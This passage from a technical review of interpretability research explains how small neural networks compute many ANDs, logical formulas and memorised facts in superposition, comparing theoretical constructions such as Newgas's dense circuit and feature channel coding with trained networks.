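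Adler and Shavit give a different explanation. In the version that beats their bound, the inputs and outputs each have their own coordinate, and only the hidden neurons are in superposition. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the readout matrix then has 499,500 rows and about half a billion entries. Rearranging its rows changes the order of the outputs without changing the hidden layer, so even a network that had to handle every possible order would need no extra neurons. The lower bound on parameters still holds, but the bound on neurons does not follow from it, because the matrices aren't square.

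The limit of √(m′ log m′) neurons is therefore a poor standard for judging a network trained on universal-AND. Newgas says that his model doesn't approach the limits proved by Adler and Shavit because he restricts the number of neurons but allows many parameters. Their bound is more relevant when the network has to learn an arbitrary set of formulas and can store little of it outside the hidden layer.

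### Running whole networks in superposition

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) replaced the individual ANDs with whole small networks. A large network with d neurons per layer has to compute T small networks, each with w neurons per layer. Since d is less than Tw, the small networks can't all have their own neurons. At most z of them are active on a given input.

A 2025 version corrects the original, which underestimated how errors grow over several layers. It copies each small neuron onto several neurons of the large network, and no two small neurons share more than one large neuron. Averaging the copies recovers the small neuron's value. The corrected version depends on inactive networks staying at zero when they receive a little noise, which ReLUs can ensure if their inputs are kept far enough below zero.

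Ignoring logarithmic factors, the large network then has room for about d²/(z²w²) small ones. If d = 10,000, w = 10 and z = 2, it has room for about 250,000 small networks, compared with 1,000 if each had its own neurons. The small networks together still have fewer weights than the large one. The number of parameters sets the limit, as in the work of Adler and Shavit.

The largest error in this construction first appears in the second layer. An active network disturbs inactive ones that share its neurons, and the disturbance becomes noise in the next layer. This noise doesn't arise in a network with one hidden layer, so such a network doesn't have to learn to suppress it. Most of the trained examples have one hidden layer, so what they learn may be a poor guide to deeper networks.

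The researchers who corrected the construction predict that almost any network that computes in superposition over several layers will use only a small share of its neurons for each circuit, because otherwise the errors would become too large. Several active circuits can still together switch on much of a layer. The prediction is based on their error calculations and is not a theorem. The dense Gaussian readout doesn't contradict it, because that readout involves only one layer of computation.

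If only one small network is ever active, a large network can avoid errors. The construction divides the d neurons into blocks of w and assigns each small network an ordered pair of blocks, i and j. The data starts in block i and alternates between the two blocks. The weights from i to j hold one layer of the small network, and the weights from j to i hold the next. A few extra neurons encode the two block numbers and apply a large negative bias to all the other blocks, which sets them to zero.

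The blocks form (d/w)² ordered pairs, so d = 1,024 and w = 8 give room for 16,384 small networks. The extra neurons bring the width to 1,159, and the large network needs two more layers than the small ones. The method doesn't extend directly to several networks being active at once, because their data would collide.

### The results side by side

In this table, "~" means logarithmic factors are omitted, and the desired error ε is constant unless it appears. Hänni and colleagues don't state parameter counts, so the figures in their rows are calculated from the sizes of the weight matrices.

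| Result and task | Neurons | Parameters | Error criterion | Active inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues: every pairwise AND, one input per coordinate | ~1/ε² | ~m, plus ~m² in the readout | Every output within ε on every allowed input | At most s, fixed |
| Hänni and colleagues: the same task, sparse construction, inputs in superposition | ~m^(2/3) (abstract) or ~√m (theorem) | The square of the width, plus the readout | Every output within ε on every allowed input | At most s, fixed |
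| Hänni and colleagues: the same task, Gaussian weights, inputs in superposition | d, for m up to any fixed power of d | d², plus the readout | Error of ~1/√d | Exactly s, fixed |
| Hänni and colleagues: boolean circuit with m values per step | ~m^(2/3)s² per layer | ~m^(4/3)s⁴ per layer | Within ε on all but a negligible share of allowed inputs | At most s at every step |
| Adler and Shavit: lower bound for any ordered list of m′ ANDs | At least of order √(m′ log m′), for square matrices | At least of order m′ log m′ bits | Wrong on less than half of the test inputs | Two |
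| Adler and Shavit: construction for the same task | Order √m′ log m′ | Order m′(log m′)² | Exact | At most two; more at exponential cost |
| Li and colleagues: every pairwise AND read from a stored code | 2s log m to 16s log m stored dimensions, plus one threshold unit per AND | Not counted | All outputs correct with high probability, or expected number of errors near zero | s, growing much more slowly than any power of m |
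| T small networks of width w, several active | ~zw√T per layer | ~z²w²T per layer | Small error in every small network | At most z small networks |
| T small networks of width w, one active | (w + 1)√T + log₂√T per layer | About (w + 1)²T per layer | Exact | One small network |

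## Training on the AND of every pair of inputs, 2024 to 2025

Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni trained networks on the universal-AND task while developing the theory, and reported what they saw, which they called weak evidence, in the comments under their January 2024 post. A year later, Newgas trained networks on the same task and worked out how the networks solved it.

### The theorists' own runs

The theorists trained one narrow network with one hidden layer to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, and another to compute every XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is on. Then they replaced the hidden weights with random draws from a standard Gaussian, set the biases to zero, and trained only the readout. With 100 inputs and 100 neurons, the errors were about as small as before, so training the hidden layer seemed to add little.

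They didn't yet know how small an error should count as success, but they offered for comparison the formula (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1/4, which is within 1/4 of the AND in all four cases without using a ReLU. Nearly all the errors in the experiment were smaller than that. For XOR, no linear formula does better than always answering 1/2.

The choice of loss mattered because a network can get a low average error by always outputting zero. The theorists got their best results with a higher power of the error and extra weight on the outputs that should be 1. They thought lower powers might train better with that weighting.

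Hänni then sketched an argument for why a random hidden layer is enough. To read "x₁ AND x₂", give each neuron the coefficient

α·[both weights positive] + β·[weight from x₁ positive] + γ·[weight from x₂ positive] + δ

where a bracket is 1 if its condition holds for that neuron and 0 otherwise. The same four numbers α, β, γ and δ serve for every neuron. Two bits have four possible cases, and in those cases the expected readout should be 0, 0, 0 and 1. This gives four equations for four unknowns, and in a wide layer the actual readout is close to its expected value. The sign-based readout that Hänni and colleagues later used in their proof is the case α = 4, β = γ = −2 and δ = 1, up to scale.

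The theorists estimated that the average error falls in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of neurons, and guessed that the constant was below 10. At 100 neurons, a constant of 10 would allow an average error of 1, so the estimate is of little use for their own experiment. One reader pointed out that with 100 inputs and 100 neurons, the sparse construction's formula for the connection probability gives 2.12, though a probability can't exceed 1. The theorists replied that they had designed the construction for the limit of large widths, and that trained networks probably did something messier and more efficient.

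### The task and the loss

Boris the Brave's *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* (2025), a short post on Newgas's blog, announced the work in March 2025, and the paper followed in July. The standard network has 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and exactly three active inputs in every example. Each input and each output has its own coordinate, so nothing enters or leaves the network in superposition:

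y = ReLU(Wx + b), z = Ry + c

The output lists every ordered pair for convenience, so it has 10,000 entries. Each AND appears twice, and the entries that pair an input with itself are unused. The hidden layer has 100,000 weights and the readout has 10 million. Newgas made the readout large so that only nonlinear operations would be scarce, and describes it as a stand-in for later layers that need many of the ANDs.

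The loss is the root mean square error, which has the same minimum as L2 loss. Of the 4,950 pairs in each example, three have both inputs on, 291 have one on, and 4,656 have neither on. Newgas weighted the errors so that these three groups would contribute equally. If the weights are inversely proportional to the group sizes, an error on a pair with both inputs on counts 97 times as much as an error on a pair with one on, and 1,552 times as much as an error on a pair with neither on.

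Training also used weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Each network trained for 6,000 epochs, long enough for a regular pattern to appear in the weights.

### How the learned circuit computes an AND

Each neuron's input weights took only two values, u and l, assigned to the inputs with no visible pattern. Newgas gives u = 0.1 and l = −0.25 as representative, with about three-quarters of the inputs getting u. Since no weight is near zero, every neuron responds to every input.

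For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four classes. In class A both inputs have the upper weight, in class C both have the lower weight, and in classes B1 and B2 only the first or only the second has the upper weight. Newgas gives the fraction of neurons in each class as p² for A, (1 − p)² for C, and p(1 − p) for each of B1 and B2, where p is the share of upper weights. With 1,000 neurons and p = 0.75, that is about 560 in A, 60 in C, and 190 in each of B1 and B2.

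Suppose for now that no other input is on, and that each neuron has a bias of 0.05. The neurons then have these values:

| Active inputs | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| x₂ only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND. It depends entirely on the ReLU, because without the ReLU the values in A and C would always have the same sum as those in B1 and B2, and the readout would be zero in every row. To compute the AND, the readout averages the neurons in each class, adds the averages for A and C, subtracts those for B1 and B2, and multiplies by a constant. Every pair uses the same 1,000 neurons, divided into classes differently, so every neuron contributes to every output.

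Other active inputs interfere by raising or lowering each neuron's value. In the first three rows, this interference cancels out on average, because for each class the readout adds, it subtracts another with the same expected value. In the last row, interference changes the size of the result, and a different constant corrects for that. With exactly one other input on, the constant is about 3.8 instead of 4.

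Although the learned weights are described as dense, they resemble the sparse construction. Exactly three inputs are on in every example, so adding 0.25 to all of a neuron's weights and subtracting 0.75 from its bias leaves its value unchanged. The weights become 0.35 and 0 and the bias becomes −0.70. Dividing everything by 0.35 then gives weights of 1 and 0 and a bias of −2. Hänni and colleagues use the same type of neuron, but this one connects to 75 per cent of the inputs and switches on only if it connects to all three active ones.

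Weight decay probably explains why training arrived at 0.1 and −0.25 instead of 0.35 and 0. Among equivalent versions of a neuron, the sum of squared weights is smallest when the weights average about zero, and Newgas found that the trained weights did. The versions are equivalent only when the number of active inputs is fixed. In a run where that number varied across examples, the weights separated less neatly into two values.

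### How the error depends on width and active inputs

Newgas estimates that the variance of each output is proportional to s²/d. One factor of s comes from interference, because each of about s other active inputs adds either u or l to a neuron, which gives a variance of s(u − l)²p(1 − p). The ReLU multiplies this variance by a constant β, and averaging over a class divides it by the number of neurons in the class.

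The other factor of s comes from amplification. The readout works because the four classes lie at different distances from the bend in the ReLU. Interference scatters the neurons in each class over a range that grows as √s, which makes the classes harder to tell apart, so the readout has to multiply their difference by about 4√s instead of 4. Multiplying an output by 4√s multiplies its variance by 16s. Adding up the four classes and simplifying gives

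variance ≈ 16β(u − l)²s² / (p(1 − p)d)

With the representative weights and β = 0.34, the value for a bell curve centred on zero, this is about 3.6s²/d. A standard error of 0.1 with three active inputs would take about 3,200 neurons. Doubling the number of active inputs would quadruple the required width, and so would halving the error. The total number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula.

The estimate is too pessimistic for three active inputs, because the readout multiplies by 3.8 rather than 4√3 (about 6.9). An exact calculation is easy here because each neuron's value is either 0.35 or 0 with these weights and a bias of 0.05. At 1,000 neurons, the standard error is about 0.02 for pairs with both inputs on, 0.06 for pairs with one on, and 0.11 for pairs with neither on. Reducing the last figure to 0.1 takes about 1,230 neurons, a quarter of the number the naive solution needs to compute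 all 4,950 ANDs.

A worst-case guarantee requires far more neurons. With 100 inputs there are 161,700 possible examples, each with 4,950 outputs. That makes about 800 million errors, the largest of which will be around six times the standard error. Keeping them all below 0.1 with this readout would take roughly 45,000 neurons, nine times as many as the naive solution. At this size, sharing neurons saves width only if occasional large errors are acceptable.

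### Comparison with the sparse construction

To explain why training found the dense circuit, Newgas compares its variance with that of the sparse construction at the same width. The sparse construction's variance is of order s/(√d log²m). The dense circuit has the lower variance if s is less than about √d/log²m. On this estimate, the sparse construction should have the lower variance when many inputs are active, or when m grows while the width stays fixed.

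However, the estimate doesn't explain the result. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, √d/log²m is only about 1.5, so if we ignore constants, the sparse construction should outperform the dense circuit when three inputs are active. The dense circuit should do better only above about 4,000 neurons, yet Newgas found it in much narrower networks.

The estimate also leaves out bias, meaning errors that don't average to zero. In the earlier example of the sparse construction, with 1,000 neurons and three active inputs, the average readout for a pair with one active input is 0.2 instead of 0. This bias adds 0.04 to the expected squared error, compared with only 0.018 from the variance. The dense readout doesn't have this bias.

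When the bias is included, the sparse construction is no longer more accurate in the region where it was supposed to be. The threshold √d/log²m is the reciprocal of the connection probability. If s is above it, the average neuron connects to more than one active input, and the false signal from a pair with one active input is larger than the true signal. Reducing the connection probability lowers the bias but leaves fewer neurons to average over. With the best choice of probability, the squared error is of order (s²/d)^(2/3), compared with s²/d for the dense circuit. Up to constants, the dense circuit is therefore better whenever s²/d is well below 1, and neither circuit is accurate otherwise.

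This applies to pairs with one active input. When neither input is active, the sparse construction does better at this size, with an expected squared error of about 0.004, compared with 0.012 for the dense circuit. Nearly all pairs have no active input, so which construction is better overall depends heavily on how much weight their errors get.

Training experiments have not settled whether gradient descent finds the sparse construction in large networks. Newgas varied the width and the number of active inputs, but with only 100 inputs in total, and he acknowledges that he didn't do a full sweep. Testing the construction where its proof applies would take many more inputs and enough neurons for connections to be rare. With 1,000 inputs, the published formula requires over 200,000 neurons to bring the connection probability down to one in ten, and the readout would then have about 100 billion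 weights.

### Wider layers and more active inputs

The same two-valued pattern appeared in networks with 20 to 10,000 neurons, with more noise in the narrower ones, but the pattern alone doesn't show that the narrowest networks were accurate. With 20 neurons, the readout described above would have a standard error of about 0.8 on pairs with neither input on, so a trained readout would presumably have to shrink its outputs greatly.

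More surprisingly, Newgas found no sign of the naive solution even in networks with 4,950 or more neurons, where it would compute every AND exactly. These networks still spread every AND over all their neurons, with some error. Weight decay is a likely reason. With the representative weights and the best division of scale between the two layers, the dense circuit's squared weights add up to about 6,000 at any width, compared with at least 20,000 for the naive solution. Strong enough weight decay would therefore give the dense circuit a lower total loss despite its errors. Newgas reports no run without weight decay, so gradient descent may instead have failed to reach the naive solution.

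With about ten or more active inputs, training tended to produce one of two simpler results instead of the circuit, especially when the network had no more neurons than inputs. Some networks approximated every AND with a sum, roughly 0.4(x₁ + x₂). In others, the hidden weights stayed at their initial values and only the readout changed. With 50 active inputs and 100 neurons, the weights were spread more evenly and class C had disappeared.

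The variance estimate suggests why, since it gives the dense circuit a standard error of about 1.9 with ten active inputs and 100 neurons, which makes the circuit useless. The additive formula is never off by more than 0.4.

### Other boolean functions

The same hidden layer can be used to compute any function of two bits, because the four classes respond differently to the four possible inputs and some combination of them gives each function. In the table above, for example, XOR is (20/3)(B1 + B2) − (40/3)C. This readout depends heavily on class C, which has the fewest neurons to average over. If interference is equally strong in every class, the variance is about seven times that of the AND readout, so XOR needs about seven times as many neurons for the same accuracy.

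Newgas connects this with the observation that researchers can often read the XOR of two unrelated features from a language model. Someone who fits a readout for x₁ using only data where x₂ is off might get the XOR instead, because x₁ and the XOR are identical on that data. He argues that the usual penalties on large weights would normally favour x₁, because its readout has smaller coefficients.

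Three inputs divide the neurons into eight classes, which is enough to compute any function of three bits. But with p = 0.75, the smallest class has only one neuron in 64, or about 16 out of 1,000, and the error rises quickly with more inputs.

### Is this computation in superposition?

Newgas calls the result "compressed computation" and reserves "computation in superposition" for networks whose features are already in superposition when they reach the layer. The dense circuit doesn't meet that definition, but it meets the one used here because it computes 4,950 nonlinear functions with 1,000 shared neurons. It also fits the definition that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use, although they don't count it among the earlier trained examples.

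Giving each input its own coordinate makes the task easier, because features that are off then cause no interference. The dense circuit would probably still work on superposed inputs. Random Gaussian weights do in theory, and Newgas suggests that features stored in sufficiently random directions would allow the same kind of readout, but he didn't train on such inputs.

Giving each output its own coordinate is a more serious simplification. The 10 million readout weights include a separate set for every AND, and a real network would have room for only a small fraction of these sets. The experiment therefore shows that ANDs can share neurons when parameters are plentiful.

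### What selected the dense circuit

Weighting rare cases more heavily is reasonable if later layers need the true ANDs, but it also changes which solution is best. The table below compares solutions for 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and three active inputs. The sparse construction uses a connection probability of 0.1, and the dense circuit uses the representative weights and the simple readout based on class averages. A fitted readout would lower the errors of both.

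| Solution | Mean squared error, three groups weighted equally | Total squared error per example, unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.33 | 3 |
| Naive: 1,000 exact ANDs, zero for the rest | 0.27 | 2.4 |
| Additive: 0.4(x₁ + x₂) | 0.067 | 47 |
| Sparse construction | 0.027 | 35 |
| Dense circuit | 0.005 | 58 |

The dense circuit is by far the best when the three groups have equal weights, but it is the worst without equal weights because it makes many small errors on false ANDs.

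Even with a fitted readout, shared solutions can't do much better than the naive solution under the unweighted loss. The readout is linear, so 1,000 neurons can move the 4,950 outputs in at most 1,000 independent directions. The ANDs are almost uncorrelated, so those directions can capture only slightly more than 1,000/4,950 of their variance, whatever the hidden layer computes. The exact lower limit on total squared error for this task is about 2.34, compared with 2.39 for the naive solution, so no network of this width can beat the naive solution by more than about 2 per cent. The same kind of limit applies whenever a linear readout has to produce many nearly uncorrelated outputs under plain squared error, including the task with 50 neurons and 100 ReLUs.

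So the weighting was essential, because without it there is no shared solution much better than the naive one for gradient descent to find. The weighting also affected the additive formula. Its value of 0.4 is exactly the best-fitting coefficient for x₁ + x₂ when the three groups count equally. With ten active inputs and no extra weighting, the best fit would be about 0.08.

However, the weighting didn't specify any mechanism. The loss was still a squared error and didn't reward two-valued weights or sharing neurons, so using a higher power of the error isn't the only way to make a shared solution worthwhile.

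Gradient descent's contribution to the hidden layer is less clear. Like the theorists, Newgas froze random hidden weights and trained only the readout, and found a similar pattern of readout weights. Training the hidden layer as well improved the loss only by a constant factor. He doubts that networks outside toy models would learn such clean two-valued weights. Shi and colleagues reach a related conclusion, that reading an AND from a trained layer doesn't show that the model uses it.

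Fitting a linear readout to fixed neurons under squared error is also a convex problem, so it has no bad local minima. Most of what these networks needed to learn was therefore easy. A harder test would be a task where random hidden weights do much worse than trained ones.

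## Training on particular logical formulas and memorised facts, 2025 to 2026

Training a network with a single output tests the hidden layer harder than the universal-AND task does, because the readout has only one weight per neuron and the hidden weights have to encode which inputs belong together. In 2025 and 2026, researchers trained single-output networks to evaluate logical formulas, recognise valid names and reproduce tables of random bits.

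### Feature channel coding

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on formulas that are true if at least one of several clauses is true, where each clause is an AND. They propose that the networks use feature channel coding, which gives each clause a set of neurons, called a channel, like the output channels in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. The clause's inputs have positive weights on every neuron in its channel. For the clause "x₁ AND x₂", every neuron in the channel computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with extra terms if other clauses use the same neuron.

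Suppose "x₁ AND x₂" has neurons 1, 2 and 3, and "x₃ AND x₄" has neurons 3, 4 and 5. Neuron 3 belongs to both channels, so it computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1). The readout adds up all five neurons.

| Active inputs | Neurons that switch on | Total | Is the formula true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | Yes |
| x₃, x₄ | 3, 4, 5 | 3 | Yes |
| x₁, x₃ | 3 | 1 | No |
| x₁ | None | 0 | No |

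A cutoff of 2 gives the right answer every time. Five neurons for two clauses is no improvement on one neuron per clause, but larger codes can use far fewer neurons than clauses. One can choose 35 sets of three from 15 neurons so that no two sets share more than one neuron. If exactly two inputs are on at a time, a true clause gives a total of 3 and anything else gives at most 1, so 15 neurons are enough for 35 clauses.

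This code uses only some of the neurons for each clause, unlike the dense circuit that Newgas found for universal-AND. If each variable appears in only one clause, the theoretical construction needs only output channels, so it uses the same kind of code as the proposed mechanism.

### Reading a formula from the weights

One network had 16 neurons and was trained on a formula with eight clauses. Inputs from the same clause tend to have positive weights on the same neurons, so comparing the signs of the weights shows which inputs share a clause. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit recovered the formula this way without running the network on any data. They also extracted the codes from a network trained on a simple one-dimensional vision task.

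For deeper networks, they describe each weight matrix as the product of two others. The first decodes the previous layer's channels into separate features, and the second writes each feature onto the channels where the next layer uses it. Hänni and colleagues build their matrices in much the same way when the inputs are already in superposition.

A less obvious case is an AND of ORs, such as "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₃ or x₄)". This formula is false exactly when x₁ and x₂ are both off or x₃ and x₄ are both off, so a network can compute it by detecting these pairs of off inputs. For example, the neuron ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) is on only when x₁ and x₂ are both off. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit found that a network trained on such a formula had converted it into an OR of ANDs and used the same kind of code.

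The trained codes resemble the theoretical ones in their pattern of signs, but they are less regular. All the weights in a theoretical channel are equal, while those in trained networks vary in size, and some clauses have much clearer codes than others. For clauses with four inputs, *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) looks for neurons with four positive weights, a negative bias and a positive weight to the output. It also reports that in the earlier work, accuracy rose during training as such codes emerged.

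The trained channels overlapped, even though sixteen neurons are enough to give each of the eight clauses two neurons of its own. Because the network had more neurons than clauses, this overlap isn't evidence of computation in superposition. Overlap causes no errors as long as the total stays on the correct side of the cutoff, so the loss penalises it only slightly.

### Adding clauses at a fixed width

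Testing for superposition requires more clauses than neurons. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit found that errors begin when there are about as many clauses as neurons. They saw no other mechanism take over when the codes stopped fitting, and they acknowledge that these networks don't really achieve superposition.

The theoretical construction needs about √m′ log₂ m′ neurons to compute m′ ANDs. For any list of 4 to 16 ANDs, that is at least one neuron per AND, even ignoring constant factors, so this result is not as far below what theory allows as it first appears. A network with 16 neurons is too small to show whether training can find the savings that are possible in theory for long lists.

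The inputs are also less favourable than in the main theoretical construction, which assumes at most two are active, but a true clause with four variables needs four. The code with 35 clauses on 15 neurons would still work for four-variable clauses if exactly four inputs were on and each neuron had a bias of −3. But each neuron in that code serves seven clauses and so has 28 inputs. If half of them were on, about 14, the neuron would nearly always be on, whether or not a clause was true.

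Kong and colleagues examined a network with eight hidden neurons trained on a formula of eight clauses. Each clause had four variables, and no variable appeared twice. The network reached 78.7 per cent accuracy on test data, and only four of the eight clauses had clear codes.

They then split each neuron into two, divided its inputs between the halves, and continued training with the same total number of nonzero weights. Accuracy rose to 99.4 per cent when they kept the inputs of each clause together, and to 88.7 per cent when they divided the inputs at random.

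Kong and colleagues conclude that interference between clauses that shared neurons limited the original network. The weights do show interference, but the clauses didn't need to share neurons. Eight neurons can compute this formula exactly if each handles one clause, for example with ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3). The sum of the neurons is then 0 when the formula is false and at least 1 when it is true. Kong and colleagues trained with cross-entropy, a loss that penalises a low probability for the right answer. Scaling up this solution's output would bring that loss arbitrarily close to zero.

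In this case, gradient descent failed to find even the naive solution, although that solution had almost the lowest possible loss. Training probably got stuck or stopped too early. Extra neurons made good weights easier to reach, as in the earlier experiments where one network imitated another.

A version with just as many neurons and weights, but with inputs that overlapped between the halves, generally did worse, so the number of neurons isn't the whole explanation. The best split also relied on information about the clauses that the original network didn't have. The random split may have helped less because it can separate inputs from the same clause. With eight neurons each split into equal halves at random, about two in five clauses would have no neuron that receives all four of their inputs.

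Kong and colleagues repeated the comparison with other numbers of neurons and clauses. Splitting helped most when neurons were scarce, but for networks that started with eight neurons, the benefit levelled off beyond about 16 clauses.

### Recognising eight names with six neurons

In 2026, two researchers studied a smaller task for which they could build complete solutions by hand. The network receives one of eight first names and one of eight last names, and must classify whether the pair is a famous athlete's name. Eight of the 64 possible combinations are valid, including "Babe Ruth" and "Peyton Manning" but not "Peyton Ruth". Each name has its own input, so exactly two of the 16 inputs are on at a time.

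The naive solution uses one neuron for each athlete, but the researchers' first hand-built network uses only six in total. Each neuron takes input from the first and last names of four athletes and has a bias of −1, so it switches on only if it receives both a first name and a last name. Each athlete is assigned to three neurons. The output is the sum of the six neurons' activations minus 2.5, and a positive result counts as famous.

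| Input | Neurons that switch on | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 1, 3, 5 | 0.5 | Famous |
| Peyton Ruth | 1, 3 | −0.5 | Not famous |
| Babe Jordan | None | −2.5 | Not famous |

The assignment is a binary code in which each athlete has a three-digit number and each digit has two neurons, one for a 1 and one for a 0. Babe Ruth is 111, Peyton Manning is 101 and Michael Jordan is 000. When a first name and a last name come from different athletes, one neuron activates for each digit where their numbers match. Different athletes' numbers differ in at least one digit, so a wrong pair activates at most two neurons. Of the 56 wrong pairs, 24 activate two and fall below the cutoff by only 0.5.

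This code needs two neurons per binary digit, so it saves no neurons for four athletes but needs only 12 for 64 athletes. The code computes in superposition and makes no errors, because the input always contains exactly one first name and one last name.

### A solution with two neurons

The second hand-built network uses only two neurons, however many athletes there are. Each first name gets a different number, and the matching last name gets the negative of that number. If Babe is +1, Ruth is −1 and Peyton is +2, then "Babe Ruth" adds up to 0 and "Peyton Ruth" adds up to 1.

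If t is the sum, the two neurons compute ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t). Both are zero for a valid pair, and exactly one is positive for any other pair. The output can therefore use activity in either neuron as evidence that the name is not valid. Together the neurons compute the absolute value of t, as pairs of neurons did in the small networks of 2022.

This solution avoids superposition because it computes a single quantity, the mismatch between the two names, instead of the eight ANDs. That quantity is all the task requires. The precise values of the weights contain the information that distinguishes one athlete from another. As the number of athletes grows, the network needs more precise weights but no more neurons.

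It also requires that no first or last name appear in more than one valid pair. If Michael Jordan, Michael Phelps and DeAndre Jordan were all valid, Jordan and Phelps would both need the negative of Michael's number, and DeAndre would need the same number as Michael. The network would then also accept "DeAndre Phelps".

A more serious limitation is that every valid name produces the same hidden activity, two zeros. A later layer could detect that the input named a famous athlete but not which one, so it couldn't look up the athlete's sport. In the six-neuron code, each athlete activates a different set of three neurons, so a later layer can identify the athlete.

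### What training found

The researchers gave a trained network six neurons, hoping this would leave it little room to do anything except use the binary code. It learned a mixture of two mechanisms. A couple of neurons added evidence for valid pairs, as in the first hand-built network, while others worked in pairs to detect mismatches. They hadn't expected the second mechanism, and built the two-neuron network only after finding this mechanism in the trained weights.

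They then trained networks with two neurons, using a variant of the ReLU that has a small slope for negative inputs instead of being flat. Training found the mismatch solution reliably if they initialized the neurons with negative scores. Otherwise, it needed help to escape local minima. A learning rate that fell steeply along a cosine curve worked, as did the noise from training on small batches.

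They tested the solution's stability by adding random noise to each weight in proportion to its size. Noise of about 10 per cent reduced accuracy, but further training restored a perfect solution. Recovery became harder as the noise increased. This sensitivity makes sense for a solution based on exact cancellation. If the numbers run from 1 to 8, 10 per cent noise on both halves of the largest pair typically shifts their sum by about 1, which is as large as the sum for the closest wrong pair.

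The evidence is thin, since the researchers describe only one six-neuron network and give no success rates for the two-neuron networks. Still, it shows that having fewer neurons than ANDs doesn't force a network to compute the ANDs in superposition. The network had to give only one yes-or-no answer, so it could partly replace the shared code with a simpler method that detects mismatches. That method would not be enough if the network had to output each athlete's sport.

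### Memorising a random table

This shortcut doesn't work for a table of random bits. Specifying a one-to-one pairing of 100 first names with 100 last names takes log₂(100!), or about 525, bits. If each of the 10,000 combinations is valid or invalid at random, specifying them takes 10,000 bits. A hundred pairs of cancelling numbers can't store that much unless the numbers are extremely precise.

Newgas's *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) describes networks trained to memorise a table of random bits. The network receives two tokens, each with m possible values, and must output the bit assigned to that combination. Every training step uses all m² combinations. Newgas based the task on how a language model might answer "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where one token stands for the person and the other for the question.

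He tried several ways of representing the tokens. In the simplest, every token had its own coordinate. In others, the tokens had random, overlapping directions, so the inputs were in superposition. In both cases, the best networks reached zero loss with about m²/2 parameters, or 2 bits per parameter, compared with 1.58 for the best construction he could find.

His hand-built example for a table with three rows and three columns shows how neurons can share this work. It uses two neurons, each with a bias of −1, which switch on only for certain rows combined with certain columns.

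| Row | Correct bits | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 3 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 |

Adding the two neurons' contributions gives the correct table, whereas using one neuron for each 1 in the table would have required six. Each neuron contributes a matrix of rank one, meaning that a single pattern of rows and a single pattern of columns determine all its entries. The network has to build a random matrix from a small number of these.

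A straightforward solution for larger tables gives one neuron to each row. The neuron has a weight of 1 from its row, and its weights from the columns are that row's bits. For m = 100, this takes 100 neurons and about 20,000 parameters, or half a bit per parameter. At 1.58 bits per parameter, Newgas's best construction would need about 6,300 parameters. The trained network needs about 5,000, or about 25 neurons when each token has its own coordinate.

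Training did better than the known constructions here. But this is an informal progress report, and 1.58 is only the best figure that one person found, not a proven limit. Newgas couldn't fully explain how the trained networks worked. Their solutions were spread over all the neurons, used weights of many sizes, and subtracted some neurons while adding others. The neurons' contributions weren't strictly rank one. Training has more freedom than the example above because it only has to give the correct bit the higher score, whereas the example reproduces every 0 and 1 exactly.

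### Larger fact memories

Research on storing larger sets of facts also finds that trained networks are more efficient than constructed ones. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) represents each fact as a pair of vectors, a key and a value. Given the key, the network must produce an output that matches the correct value better than any other. As with lists of ANDs, counting the possible assignments shows that the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the number of values. Dugan and colleagues note that earlier experiments consistently found that trained language models store facts at this optimal rate, up to a constant factor.

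Constructions initially lagged behind trained networks. A later one first converts each key into a short list of numbers, then expands that list into an output that matches the right value. In tests, its number of parameters grew at the same rate as in trained networks, and it needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the previous construction.

In *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), Garcia, Liu and colleagues simplified their group's earlier method. They use random hidden weights and calculate the readout directly by adding one term for each fact. Each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the input instead of applying a ReLU. With F facts, h hidden units and d numbers in each key, interference from the other facts grows roughly as √(F log F / hd). The number of facts the network can store is therefore close to its number of parameters, reduced by a logarithmic factor.

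The best version of this construction still needs about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a network trained by gradient descent. Both parameter counts grow at the same rate, so the remaining advantage of training is a constant factor. This is much stronger evidence that training can reach a theoretical scaling limit than the random-table experiment provides, although the task is different because the network recalls one fact at a time and doesn't have to compute many ANDs of the same input.

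These capacity figures assume that each key arrives exactly as stored. In a transformer, the type of network used for language models, other layers supply the key and introduce errors. Garcia and colleagues trained a network to store a set of facts and inserted it into a small transformer. It was reliable only when each correct value outscored the others by a clear margin, which required more hidden units than just giving each correct value the highest score. Newgas didn't test his networks with noisy inputs, so 2 bits per parameter may overstate how much they could store in a form other layers could use.

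## The claim that 50 neurons had learned 100 ReLU functions, and its refutation, 2025

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms and tested it on small networks. One of these had 50 ReLU neurons and appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions. Five months later, a group that included Stefan Heimersheim, one of the network's creators, showed that its low loss did not come from computing all 100 functions.

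### The network and its loss

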